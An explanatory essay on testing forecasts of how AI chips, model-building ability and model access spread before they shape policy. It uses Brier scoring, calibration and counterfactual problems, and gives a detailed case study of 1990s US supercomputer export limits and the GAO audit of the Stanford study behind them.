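# Validating forecasts of how AI capabilities, chips and model access will spread before they inform policy

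## What these forecasts predict and how a forecast is tested

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holders to others. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers chips, the ability to build capable models, and the use of those models. Several governments try to slow or steer this spread, and they need forecasts to do so. An export limit on a chip achieves little if the buyer can soon get an equivalent elsewhere, and a computing threshold that applies only to the largest developers today may apply to many more firms in three years. US officials relied on such forecasts when they set export thresholds for supercomputers in 1996, and they now rely on them for policy on AI chips, rented computing power and the release of new models.

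Validation means testing a forecast, and the method behind it, against evidence before relying on it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of human-level AI for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to learn from, and that its influential models lack independent validation. (Language models drafted most of that text; researchers directed and checked it.) Forecasts about chips and access are somewhat easier to test, because many of them come due within a year or two.

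### Hardware, capability and access

Hardware diffusion is the spread of AI chips, or of the ability to make them, to more countries and firms. Policymakers try to control it with licence thresholds and quantity caps. The US Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP, a measure of arithmetic speed weighted by the bit length of the numbers the chip handles) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The Bureau says it aims to keep the destination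 country's computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. Whether the cap achieves that depends on how many chips China will make at home, which must also be forecast.

The same regulations take into account foreign availability, which is a restricted buyer's ability to get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls. Certain licence applications get a case-by-case review when a foreign-made item performs the same function and needs no US licence.

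Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run a model of a given performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why it continues even when budgets do not grow. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms make better use of it, so the cost of training a model to a given performance falls. More actors can then afford that performance, which the paper calls the access effect. Every developer also gets more performance for its money (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread.

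Forecasters usually estimate the lag between a leading model's release and the point when another developer's model or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) matches it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Logan Graham, who heads the company's frontier red team, expected other companies to release models with similar powers in as little as six months or as many as 18, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The forecast accompanied a staged release, in which more than 40 organisations got the model first to secure their own code and open-source software. Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security firm Corridor, estimated a lag of "something like six months" for open-weight models in Platformer's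 *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

Model access is permission and practical ability to use a model, through its weights or a hosted service. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved, and predicted "broader availability in the coming weeks" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework under which the government vets the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That time limit also implies a forecast, because a 30-day review achieves little if someone else openly releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

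A user may also want remote access to chips, which means renting computing power in someone else's data centre, often abroad. The US rule of November 2026 covers data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to a company based in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Forecasts are hard to compare because the units change from rule to rule. US export rules of the 1990s rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Training thresholds use FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. FLOP therefore measures an amount of computation, while MTOPS and total processing performance (TPP) measure speed. Analysts often convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing performance. The choice of unit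 can determine whether a forecast was right. For example, a country may end up with fewer chips than predicted but more computing power, because each chip is faster.

### Four kinds of claim

Statements about diffusion that look alike on paper can differ in whether anyone will ever be able to check them.

An estimate of the present concerns a fact that already exists, such as the number of advanced chips in Chinese data centres today. The research institute Epoch AI made one in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the linear trend in AI cyber capability since early 2025. Researchers can score such an estimate against better records or a second measurement. For smuggled chips and unpublished models, better records may take years to surface, if they ever do.

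Graham's forecast of six to 18 months is unconditional because it isn't tied to any policy. It can be tested once that time has passed, if people can agree on what counts as a match.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a government adopts a given policy. Officials need these forecasts most. Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20 percent chance of some event is of little use to a decision maker who wants to know whether a particular course of action would change that chance. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if the government adopts the policy.

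Nobody can directly score a claim about what would have happened under another policy, and forecasts often make such claims implicitly. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year, because exporters apply more readily when they face a case-by-case review than a presumed refusal. The Bureau needed this modest estimate for a statute on paperwork. The rule took effect, so anyone with the licensing data can count the applications. But "more" compares that count with the number exporters would have filed in the same year under the old policy, which nobody can observe. The previous year's figure can substitute for it only on the assumption that nothing else changed.

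Arguments for withholding a powerful model have the same structure, with higher stakes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models them with two random times under restriction, the time until sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute (T_S) and the time until defenders scattered across many organisations obtain theirs (T_D). If T_S is short and T_D is long, restriction mainly delays the defenders, although the paper leaves open whether it is still better on balance, since it can delay other misuse. If a developer withholds its model, outsiders may eventually observe both times, but not the harm or benefit that release would have brought. If the developer publishes the weights, neither waiting time ever occurs, so the delay that restriction would have caused can only be estimated.

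### Scoring a forecast

Scoring starts with a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether a forecast came true. Graham's forecast, as Axios printed it, had none. Its dates are clear enough, since counting from 7 April 2026 gives a window from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2027. But "release" could mean release to the public or to a few selected customers, and Axios added in an update that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. If a limited release counts, the forecast was close to being overtaken on the day Graham made it. "Similar" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI notes that there are two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint and the much stronger one that partner organisations received in April, so a rival might match one and fall short of the other. A usable criterion would specify the version, the kind of release, a test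 and a score on it. The score could be the 83.1 percent that Axios reported for Mythos Preview, the share of cases in which it reproduced vulnerabilities and built working demonstrations at the first attempt.

Once a forecast has a criterion and a probability, the Brier score can grade it. For one yes/no event the score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose two analysts forecast that an open-weight model will match a certain closed one within a year. One says 0.9, the other 0.6, and no such model appears. The first scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Had the model appeared, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Somebody who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time, so on this question both analysts did worse than a person who claimed to know nothing.

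Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily and rewards analysts for reporting what they believe. If an analyst believes the chance is q and announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. An analyst who believes 0.6 but announces 0.9, perhaps to get a minister's attention, should expect a score of 0.33 instead of the 0.24 she would expect if she announced 0.6.

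A single score proves little, because a 90 percent forecast should fail one time in ten. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and measuring it takes many forecasts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. The questions were mostly about current facts, such as relative defence spending, and the answers reflect the officials' intuitions rather than an intelligence agency's finished work. The result is still a reason to discount a forecast of "90 percent" until the forecaster has a record on similar questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, well-specified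 questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones.

Forecasts of chip output or of lags usually give a range. If the range is a 90 percent interval, such intervals should contain the true value nine times in ten over the long run, but three or four cases are too few to show that they do. A forecaster whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth 90 percent of the time has a 0.29 probability of getting exactly three out of four forecasts right. For an overconfident forecaster whose intervals contain it only 60 percent of the time, the probability is 0.35, so a record of three out of four barely helps to tell them apart. Four out of four is better evidence, but the overconfident forecaster still achieves it about one time in eight, and the good one misses it about one time in three. With forty forecasts, the expected numbers of hits are 36 and 24, and the two forecasters are unlikely to be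 confused. This holds only if the forty forecasts are separate tests. Forty estimates that all depend on one guess about one factory's output would tend to be right or wrong together. Graham's range had no stated probability, so it could not be included in such a count.

A forecast's score also has to be compared with a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "the trend continues" that a better method must beat. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked AI models about scientific advances that came after each model's knowledge cutoff. On yes/no questions about whether an advance would occur, the models were right between 43.5 and 52.6 percent of the time, while always answering "No" would have been right 57 percent of the time. The models were much better at picking the mechanism behind an advance from four options (GPT-5.4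 reached 79.2 percent, against 25 percent for guessing). Technical experts who forecast diffusion may well have the same difficulty predicting whether something will happen, even when they understand how it would work.

Baselines can also be wrong. Mythos Preview reached its level of cyber skill about seven months ahead of the trend line in Epoch AI's analysis. An official who planned by that line would have expected such a model in about November 2026, but it came in April.

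A backtest applies a forecasting method to data up to a past date and scores its predictions against what happened next. For example, an analyst with a formula for the lag would feed it only the model releases up to the end of 2023, compare its predictions for 2024 with the actual outcomes, then move the cut-off forward and repeat. This produces scores in an afternoon that would take years to get from live forecasting. The hard part is keeping later outcomes from influencing the forecast. A language model's training cut-off hides them more or less automatically, but a person who chooses a method in 2026 already knows how 2024 turned out and will be drawn to a method that fits. A more important problem for policy is that conditions change. A formula that did well on chip sales before export controls has not been tested on buyers who are trying to get round them.

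### The missing alternative and the forecast with an audience

Once a government chooses a policy, only that policy's outcome can be observed. If it restricts a chip and the rival country falls behind, supporters credit the restriction, though the rival might have fallen behind anyway. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that forecasts about the rejected options become counterfactual, so no strictly proper scoring rule (a rule like Brier's, under which honesty earns the best expected score) can evaluate them. One theoretical remedy is to collect forecasts for every option, then choose by a lottery whose odds depend on the forecasts, so that each forecast has some chance of being scored against an outcome. But the lottery must sometimes select an option that the forecasts rate as worse, and a commerce department is unlikely to issue export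 licences that way. The paper instead proposes asking experts to forecast a proxy and choosing directly from their reports, without a lottery.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) instead judges a decision maker against an adviser who proposes alternatives to the current path. It states that such assessment is sometimes impossible and that delayed outcomes probably make it harder. In practice, analysts resort to comparisons with other times and places, and then disagree about which are comparable.

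A published forecast can also change the behaviour it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the activity it described. Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation about progress in chips and became a target for the industry; Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down a different road. A forecast that China will soon match an American chip might delay the match by persuading Washington to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, or hasten it by persuading investors to back the Chinese manufacturer.

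In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and in parallel Herbert Simon, gave Morgenstern a mathematical answer. If f(p) is the chance that an event happens once a forecast of p is public, the forecast remains accurate after publication when f(p) = p. Such a value of p exists if f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in f(p).

A forecast that informs policy can easily change the outcome it predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival will match a chip within two years with probability 0.8 if the government does nothing and 0.3 if it tightens controls, and that the government tightens controls whenever the published probability exceeds 0.5. Publishing 0.8 triggers the controls, which lower the probability to 0.3, while publishing 0.3 triggers no controls and leaves the probability at 0.8, so no single published number can be correct.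 Publishing both conditional forecasts, 0.8 without tighter controls and 0.3 with them, solves this problem, but only one of the two can ever be tested against what happens.

A stable forecast can also be uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions influence outcomes and end up perfectly calibrated, yet explain none of the variation in what happens. So when a forecaster's audience is powerful enough to affect the outcome, a calibrated record is weaker evidence of insight than it would be for a weather service.

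### Controllability and demand

Disputes over chip and model controls are mostly about two quantities, controllability and demand. Controllability is how far a government can limit who gets an item without consequences it would find unacceptable. It falls when foreign availability rises, when the item is easy to smuggle or copy, and when buyers who are barred from owning the item can rent it. Demand is the quantity buyers would take at a given price and under given rules, including their own government's. Sales figures measure demand only where no rule or shortage keeps purchases below what buyers want.

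Both depend on what would happen under rules that are not in force, so opposing sides can look at the same figures and each keep its view. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its limits on exports to China. Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. Supporters of controls can take the imports as a sign of strong Chinese demand that a stricter rule would have blocked, while opponents can take them as a sign that controls merely move the computing power across a border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that American agencies also split over whether to issue the November 2026 rule, whose text the official announcement credited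 to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Much of the information on both quantities comes from people with a stake in the answer. A chip exporter gains if officials believe that a buyer they refuse will turn to a foreign supplier, and an American customer waiting for scarce chips gains if officials believe the buyer will not. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that earlier work on decision markets, in which experts make forecasts conditional on a policy, assumed the experts had no direct interest in the decision. Such experts are rare in export control, where the people who know most about order books and factory output usually work for the companies concerned.

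## US supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

In January 1996 the Clinton administration let American firms sell much faster computers abroad without a licence. It defended the change largely by forecasting that the government would soon be unable to stop such machines from spreading. The key evidence was a Stanford University study, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress.

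The United States and Japan had coordinated their exports of the fastest computers since 1984. At first they kept a list of about ten models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold, requiring security safeguards on machines rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. By early 1994 they had raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS. Computers kept exceeding these limits, and makers of desktop workstations complained that the rules were starting to treat them as supercomputer companies.

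In 1995 the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control to reexamine the limits on supercomputer exports. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) had about three months to complete the study, *Building on the Basics*, in which they tried to replace bargaining between industry and government with a test that anyone could repeat.

### The premise test

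Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on computers make sense only if three conditions hold: some problems of great importance to national security require such machines, some countries of concern have the scientists and military capacity to work on those problems, and the machines have features that let governments control them. The first two conditions are needed to justify controls, and the third to enforce them.

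The test turns these conditions into a range of speeds, measured in MTOPS. The bottom is the speed of the fastest machine that governments cannot control or that countries of concern already get from other sources. The top is the lowest speed above the bottom that an important application needs. A limit inside the range protects every important application that controls can still protect. If the bottom rises past the needs of all the important applications, no limit can work.

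The Stanford team put the lower limit for workable controls at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. From interviews and Defense Department data on some 700 applications, they identified a group of research and development tasks that needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, that needed at least about 10,000. They forecast that the lower limit would rise to about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 (officials and auditors later quoted the 1997 figure as 7,000) and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By this forecast, uncontrollable machines would be fast enough for the least demanding research tasks in the group by 1997 and the least demanding military operations before 2000. After that, the controls could be useful only for more demanding applications.

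Everything therefore depended on what makes a machine uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues named six factors:

- Size: a small machine is easy to move and needs no special room or cooling.
- Age: owners replace and resell old machines, and the maker loses track of them.
- Scalability: the buyer may be able to add processors without the maker's help.
- Number of units in the field: a company can keep track of a dozen machines but not of tens of thousands.
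- Sales channels: when a maker sells through dealers, no single company follows a machine from factory to user.
- Price of the basic version: below about half a million dollars, many universities and corporate departments can afford one.

The most powerful uncontrollable systems of 1995, in their judgement, were multiprocessor servers such as the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge. Customers had several thousand Challenge machines. A buyer could get a basic version with a speed below the control limit for a few hundred thousand dollars and add processors later. Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident that they still knew where nearly all their machines were, but they could not know how powerful each one had become.

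The forecast for 1997 relied on a rule of thumb that a machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after its maker first ships it, when a successor appears and a second-hand market forms. Machines due to become uncontrollable in 1997 were therefore already going on sale in 1995, and their speeds were known. The two-year figure was the weakest part of the forecast. The team introduced it with the words "we feel" and offered only loose evidence for it. They wrote that where product cycles last only a year or two, resale markets are extensive two to three years after a launch. One maker of high-end systems told them that customers removed half of its machines within four years.

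### The rule of January 1996

The administration sorted countries into four tiers according to the risk it saw in exporting to them.

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Latin America and much of South-East Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-proliferation users; above 7,000 for everyone |
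| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a customer in tier 3 was civilian or military. In China this was often hard to tell without information that only the US government had. Congress partly reversed the change through a defence act for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 and gave officials ten days to object.

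The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was at the top of the Stanford range for 1995. If the study was right, machines below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and the administration lost nothing by lifting controls on them. But in January 1996 it also lifted controls on machines between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, which Goodman and colleagues expected to become uncontrollable only in late 1996 or 1997. The decision therefore relied on a forecast for these machines and on an estimate of current conditions for slower ones.

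The study does not explain why the military limit was 2,000 MTOPS. If nobody could control machines of 4,000 MTOPS, requiring a licence at 2,000 for a Chinese or Russian weapons laboratory would achieve little. Officials told GAO that they had chosen 2,000 to be conservative, but could not produce a document showing how they arrived at it.

### What GAO found missing

Senator Thad Cochran asked for the audit after American computers had reached nuclear weapons complexes in Russia and China. One Russian weapons laboratory had received 17 of them illegally.

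GAO's central finding was that the Stanford team had no empirical evidence or analysis to support its claim of uncontrollability. The abstract of the team's study, *Building on the Basics*, presents it as an established fact that certain computers cannot be effectively controlled. GAO's criticism is too sweeping for the parts of the study that describe how particular computer models were sold, what they cost and how far a user could upgrade them. It is fair as a criticism of the study's inference from those facts to a loss of control, because the team presumed that some machines would leak from lawful buyers to countries of concern and did not measure how many.

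They also did not estimate what it would cost to prevent this. They treated a machine as uncontrollable when the government and industry could no longer track it at a tolerable cost. They asserted that the cost was no longer tolerable, but GAO pointed out that they had never calculated it. Under this definition, a machine can become uncontrollable because nobody wants to pay to track it. Cochran raised this at a hearing on the day GAO published its report, in an exchange recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Harold Johnson, who led the audit, agreed that if nobody was willing to spend any money, the machines would clearly be uncontrollable.

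GAO also found the thresholds for the six factors vague. The number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult, for example, could be anything from 200 to several thousand. This range reflected the differing estimates of computer companies, and it is wide enough to settle many cases either way. Between January 1996 and September 1997 American firms exported 3,967 high-performance computers, of which 329 ran at 7,000 MTOPS or more. By the strictest company's estimate, 329 machines were already too many to track, while by the loosest they were easily manageable. (Domestic sales and later upgrades would add an unknown number.)

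The study also left out foreign uses of the machines. The two departments had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with them, but the study covered only American uses. Its principal author told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect the data needed for such an assessment. The study recommended collecting the data, but the administration changed the rule without waiting for it. A former Defense official said that nobody had assigned the department to assess the threat. GAO noted in a companion report that, by September 1998, nuclear weapons were the only application for which officials had identified how particular countries might use the machines.

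The Department of Energy had finished that nuclear study in June 1998, and its findings show a weakness in how the Stanford team applied its test. The study concluded that faster computers would have the greatest potential impact on China's nuclear programme, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had gained data from their tests in May 1998, could perhaps now make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues had put the top of their range at 7,000 MTOPS because a group of American applications began there, but countries with newer weapons programmes could benefit from much less. There were therefore dangerous uses below 4,000 MTOPS and countries able to pursue them. The only remaining argument against control was that it could not work, and GAO had found no evidence for that claim.

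The study's authors disagreed with GAO. Johnson told the senators that the authors considered their information sufficient for their conclusions, although they had no data on how many machines were in use at any particular speed. His colleague Jeffrey Phillips added that they were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable" and had admitted that they did not meet its terms when they applied it to machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. This concession is damaging, but the account of it comes from the auditors they disagreed with.

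William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, responded for the administration that the authors had substantial confidential data from companies on sales and competition that they were not free to publish. Even if those data were excellent, only the few people with access could use them to check the forecast.

GAO wanted officials to establish the danger first and then ask what they could control. Reinsch acknowledged that they had begun with what was controllable, but he also defended this order, arguing that studying the danger of machines already out of reach was an "arid discussion". An engineer could design a nuclear weapon on an office PC, he said, so sales of PCs did harm national security, but the government could do little about it. The argument is good for PCs, but applying it to machines of 4,000 MTOPS assumes that the government could not control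 those either, which was the point in dispute.

The Defense Department insisted that it had considered the risks in 1995, and Reinsch told the hearing that the department itself had recommended the limits the president adopted. GAO asked for the analysis but received no document containing one. The National Security Council, which had chaired the discussions between agencies, refused to meet GAO's auditors, who therefore could not rule out that a better study existed.

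Reinsch had another reason for relaxing the controls that did not depend on the forecast. The Pentagon accounted for less than a tenth of the computer companies' business but needed their best products. Exports brought in about half of the companies' revenue and helped pay for their research. An official who accepted this argument might have favoured a higher limit even if the government could have enforced the old one.

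### Foreign suppliers and American machines abroad

Much of the dispute came from two ways a control might fail. A restricted buyer might find a foreign supplier, a problem known as foreign availability, or American machines might reach the buyer through third countries after their makers had lost track of them.

GAO used the Export Administration Act's definition of foreign availability, which counted only supplies that were unrestricted, of comparable quality, and plentiful enough to defeat the purpose of the controls. It found little evidence of such supplies. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales overseas. Three Japanese firms competed worldwide, but two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries. One German firm had made several sales to those countries, and a British firm had never sold a machine outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls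 similar to the American ones.

Tier 3 countries were not close to supplying themselves either. American officials believed China's own machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but the officials could not confirm it. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

Reinsch largely accepted these findings but told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that GAO had probably given "the right answer to the wrong question". He said a weapons programme might need only four, five or perhaps ten computers, so it did not matter whether China could compete with IBM. He added that thousands of American machines were on open sale in Europe and Asia. A member of his staff had searched the internet and found sites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel selling computers, many above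 2,000 MTOPS. GAO's findings partly support him. Foreign officials said they did not enforce American rules on the re-export of machines sold without a licence, and GAO could not establish whether improper re-exports from tier 1 had occurred.

The difference between foreign availability and the loss of American machines matters when testing a forecast of uncontrollability. The first depends on factories and laws in other countries, which an American licensing office cannot change by itself. The second depends partly on how many machines the United States exports and on what terms. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which commented on the audit, observed that the United States itself helps create foreign availability by transferring computers and parts.

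Better licensing could also have restored some control. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer returned to the question for the government in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). GAO reports that they discussed judging each computer by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, instead of its speed when exported. Officials would then no longer have to worry about a buyer adding processors unnoticed, and in GAO's view the machines would become controllable again. The 1995 forecast therefore depended on a particular licensing procedure, though officials had treated it as a fact about computers.

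The forecast may also have helped cause what it predicted. American firms exported 301 high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 3,330 in fiscal 1997, and each sale added to the number of machines abroad that had to be tracked. But the market was already growing fast regardless of the forecast. Sales to tier 3 rose about sevenfold, from 25 to 171, while sales to tier 1 rose about tenfold. The comparison is rough because the 1996 rule also freed sales to tier 1, and the minimum speed for counting a machine rose from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. GAO warned against attributing all of the change in exports to the new controls.

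### Clusters of ordinary computers

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to work on a task together. Goodman and colleagues had little doubt that most clusters were uncontrollable in 1995, since anyone could build one from standard workstations, commercial network equipment and free software. Under their test, clusters might have set the bottom of the range, but Goodman and colleagues gave them only minimal weight.

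Their reason was that the MTOPS rating mostly reflects the speed of the processors and barely reflects how fast they exchange data. The networks in most clusters were 10 to 100 times worse in capacity and delay than the connections inside an integrated machine. This hardly matters for tasks that split into independent pieces, such as some kinds of image analysis, but it matters a great deal in weather prediction, where the processors depend on one another's results. A limit based on clusters would have released from control integrated machines that could do far more than clusters with the same rating.

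Leaving out clusters was reasonable for a limit on single machines, but it left a growing gap in the forecast of what restricted countries could do. GAO lists a 1998 personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS. Eighteen of these add up on paper to more than 7,000 MTOPS, the level above which a single machine needed a licence for any buyer in China. The Stanford team cited studies in which clusters of up to about 16 workstations matched more integrated systems on many applications. Clusters were well suited to code-breaking, one of the original reasons for controlling supercomputers, because each computer can try different keys independently. Reinsch reminded the senators that enthusiasts had recently broken a 56-bit code with thousands of computers working together.

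Specialists disagreed about how mature cluster technology was. Phillips told the hearing that the slowest part of a cluster holds back the whole, and that most people in the field expected to overcome such problems. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later defined a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers.

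### Scoring the forecast

Reinsch argued that anyone who looked at computer sales in 1998 could see that the 1995 study's predictions had come true. By his figures, firms had sold thousands of machines rated at 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand rated at 5,000 to 10,000, and some hundreds of faster ones.

Those figures are consistent with the forecast but don't quite confirm it, and the study set no number of machines as a resolution criterion. If the criterion had been a few thousand machines of 7,500 MTOPS or more in use by the end of 1997, the figures would not settle whether the forecast passed. Reinsch's middle band starts well below 7,500 MTOPS, and he was speaking nine months after that date. GAO's count of exports is lower, with 425 machines of 5,000 to 9,999 MTOPS in the 21 months to September 1997, but it leaves out domestic sales and later upgrades. If the criterion had been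 several hundred machines, the forecast would probably have passed.

The Stanford team's forecast looks better when compared with a simple baseline. Reinsch cited Moore's Law as a doubling of chip performance every 18 months. An official who applied this rate to the midpoint of the 1995 estimate, 4,500 MTOPS, would have expected the fastest uncontrollable machine to reach 18,000 MTOPS by mid-1998. The study's forecast, which rose from 7,500 in 1997 to more than 16,000 before 2000, implies roughly 11,000 to 12,000 by September 1998. Reinsch said at that time that the government could not realistically keep weapons developers from secretly obtaining computers "much below 10,000 MTOPS". If he was right, the study's forecast was somewhat too high and the Moore's Law estimate would have been far too high. But his figure was also a judgement, and he was defending the policy.

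There is little direct evidence that machines escaped control. The agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American computers beyond the permitted speed. The 17 machines in the Russian weapons laboratory got there through illegal exports, which the government discovered. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Because the failure was the exporter's, the case is little evidence of whether second-hand machines were reaching buyers the controls were meant to exclude. The advertisements that Reinsch's staff found show that such machines were for sale, but not who bought them.

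Officials seldom checked on exported computers, so the lack of known cases does not prove that control was working. Embassy staff made 20 checks on exported digital computers in three years, and special teams visited another 19 sites in 1997. China allowed no such checks until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. A check could confirm that a computer was still in place, but usually not what its owner was doing with it.

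The new rule also removed much of the opportunity to find out how many machines China and India would have obtained under the old limit, because a Chinese civilian buyer who could order a machine of 5,000 MTOPS from its maker had no reason to smuggle one. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 high-performance computers and India bought 19, all without individual licences. Johnson told the senators that all of them were between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Nobody can work out the number under the old limit from these purchases, but they do show that the band from 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, where the decision had depended on a forecast, made no difference to recorded sales to either country in that period.

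The forecast for the end of the decade was right in direction. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in 1998 that hardware controls were still viable, although much weaker than in the past. They found it increasingly difficult to identify an extremely important application that was likely to interest a country of concern and needed a machine that governments could still control. The administration made further major changes to the controls in 1999, based largely on the study, according to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry for *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the result of a later review, which found that widely available computers had "more than exceeded our 1995 control levels". This supports the prediction that ordinary machines would overtake the limits, but it does not confirm the 16,000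 MTOPS figure, and it comes from the government that was setting the controls.

GAO's audit does not show that the forecast was wrong. The auditors deliberately avoided saying where the limits should be, and Johnson thought machines below 2,000 MTOPS were probably widely available, although he had no data on that either. The auditors did describe the missing test. GAO wrote that to call a machine uncontrollable, officials would need actual data, an estimate of what enforcement would cost, and a comparison with other procedures that might extend control.

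The Stanford team was broadly right about which computers would be on the market, and its evidence for this was better than GAO acknowledged, because the machines of 1997 were already on sale when the team wrote. Its evidence that the government could not keep those machines from a weapons laboratory was weak, and later events did not strengthen it. A licence requirement might have delayed a Chinese laboratory by several years or by a few weeks. Nobody had estimated the delay before the limit changed, and it could not be measured afterwards.

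## Nuclear proliferation forecasts and the use of historical analogies

The supercomputer forecast of 1995 was one forecast about one product, so its score is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are in general. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation provide a longer record. American intelligence agencies and outside experts have named likely new nuclear states since the 1940s, and scholars have compared many of those forecasts with what happened.

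### Right suspects, wrong dates

Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), written for the Brookings Institution, surveyed six decades of nuclear proliferation forecasts, using declassified American documents and English-language scholarship. Most forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread to more countries, and sooner, than they did. Independent experts overestimated the spread by more than the intelligence agencies did.

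In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy told reporters that there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. China tested a weapon in 1964, and most analysts believe that Israel built its first around 1967. India first tested one in May 1974, fifteen months after McNamara's decade ended. South Africa built a small arsenal later and then dismantled it. The other four never built one. Two of McNamara's eight countries had nuclear weapons within the decade and four eventually did, so his forecast was much closer than Kennedy's.

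The British analyst Leonard Beaton went further in a 1966 book, which suggested there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. There are nine today. In a 1962 book, published before China's 1964 nuclear test, he and John Maddox had argued that countries able to build the bomb could be persuaded not to.

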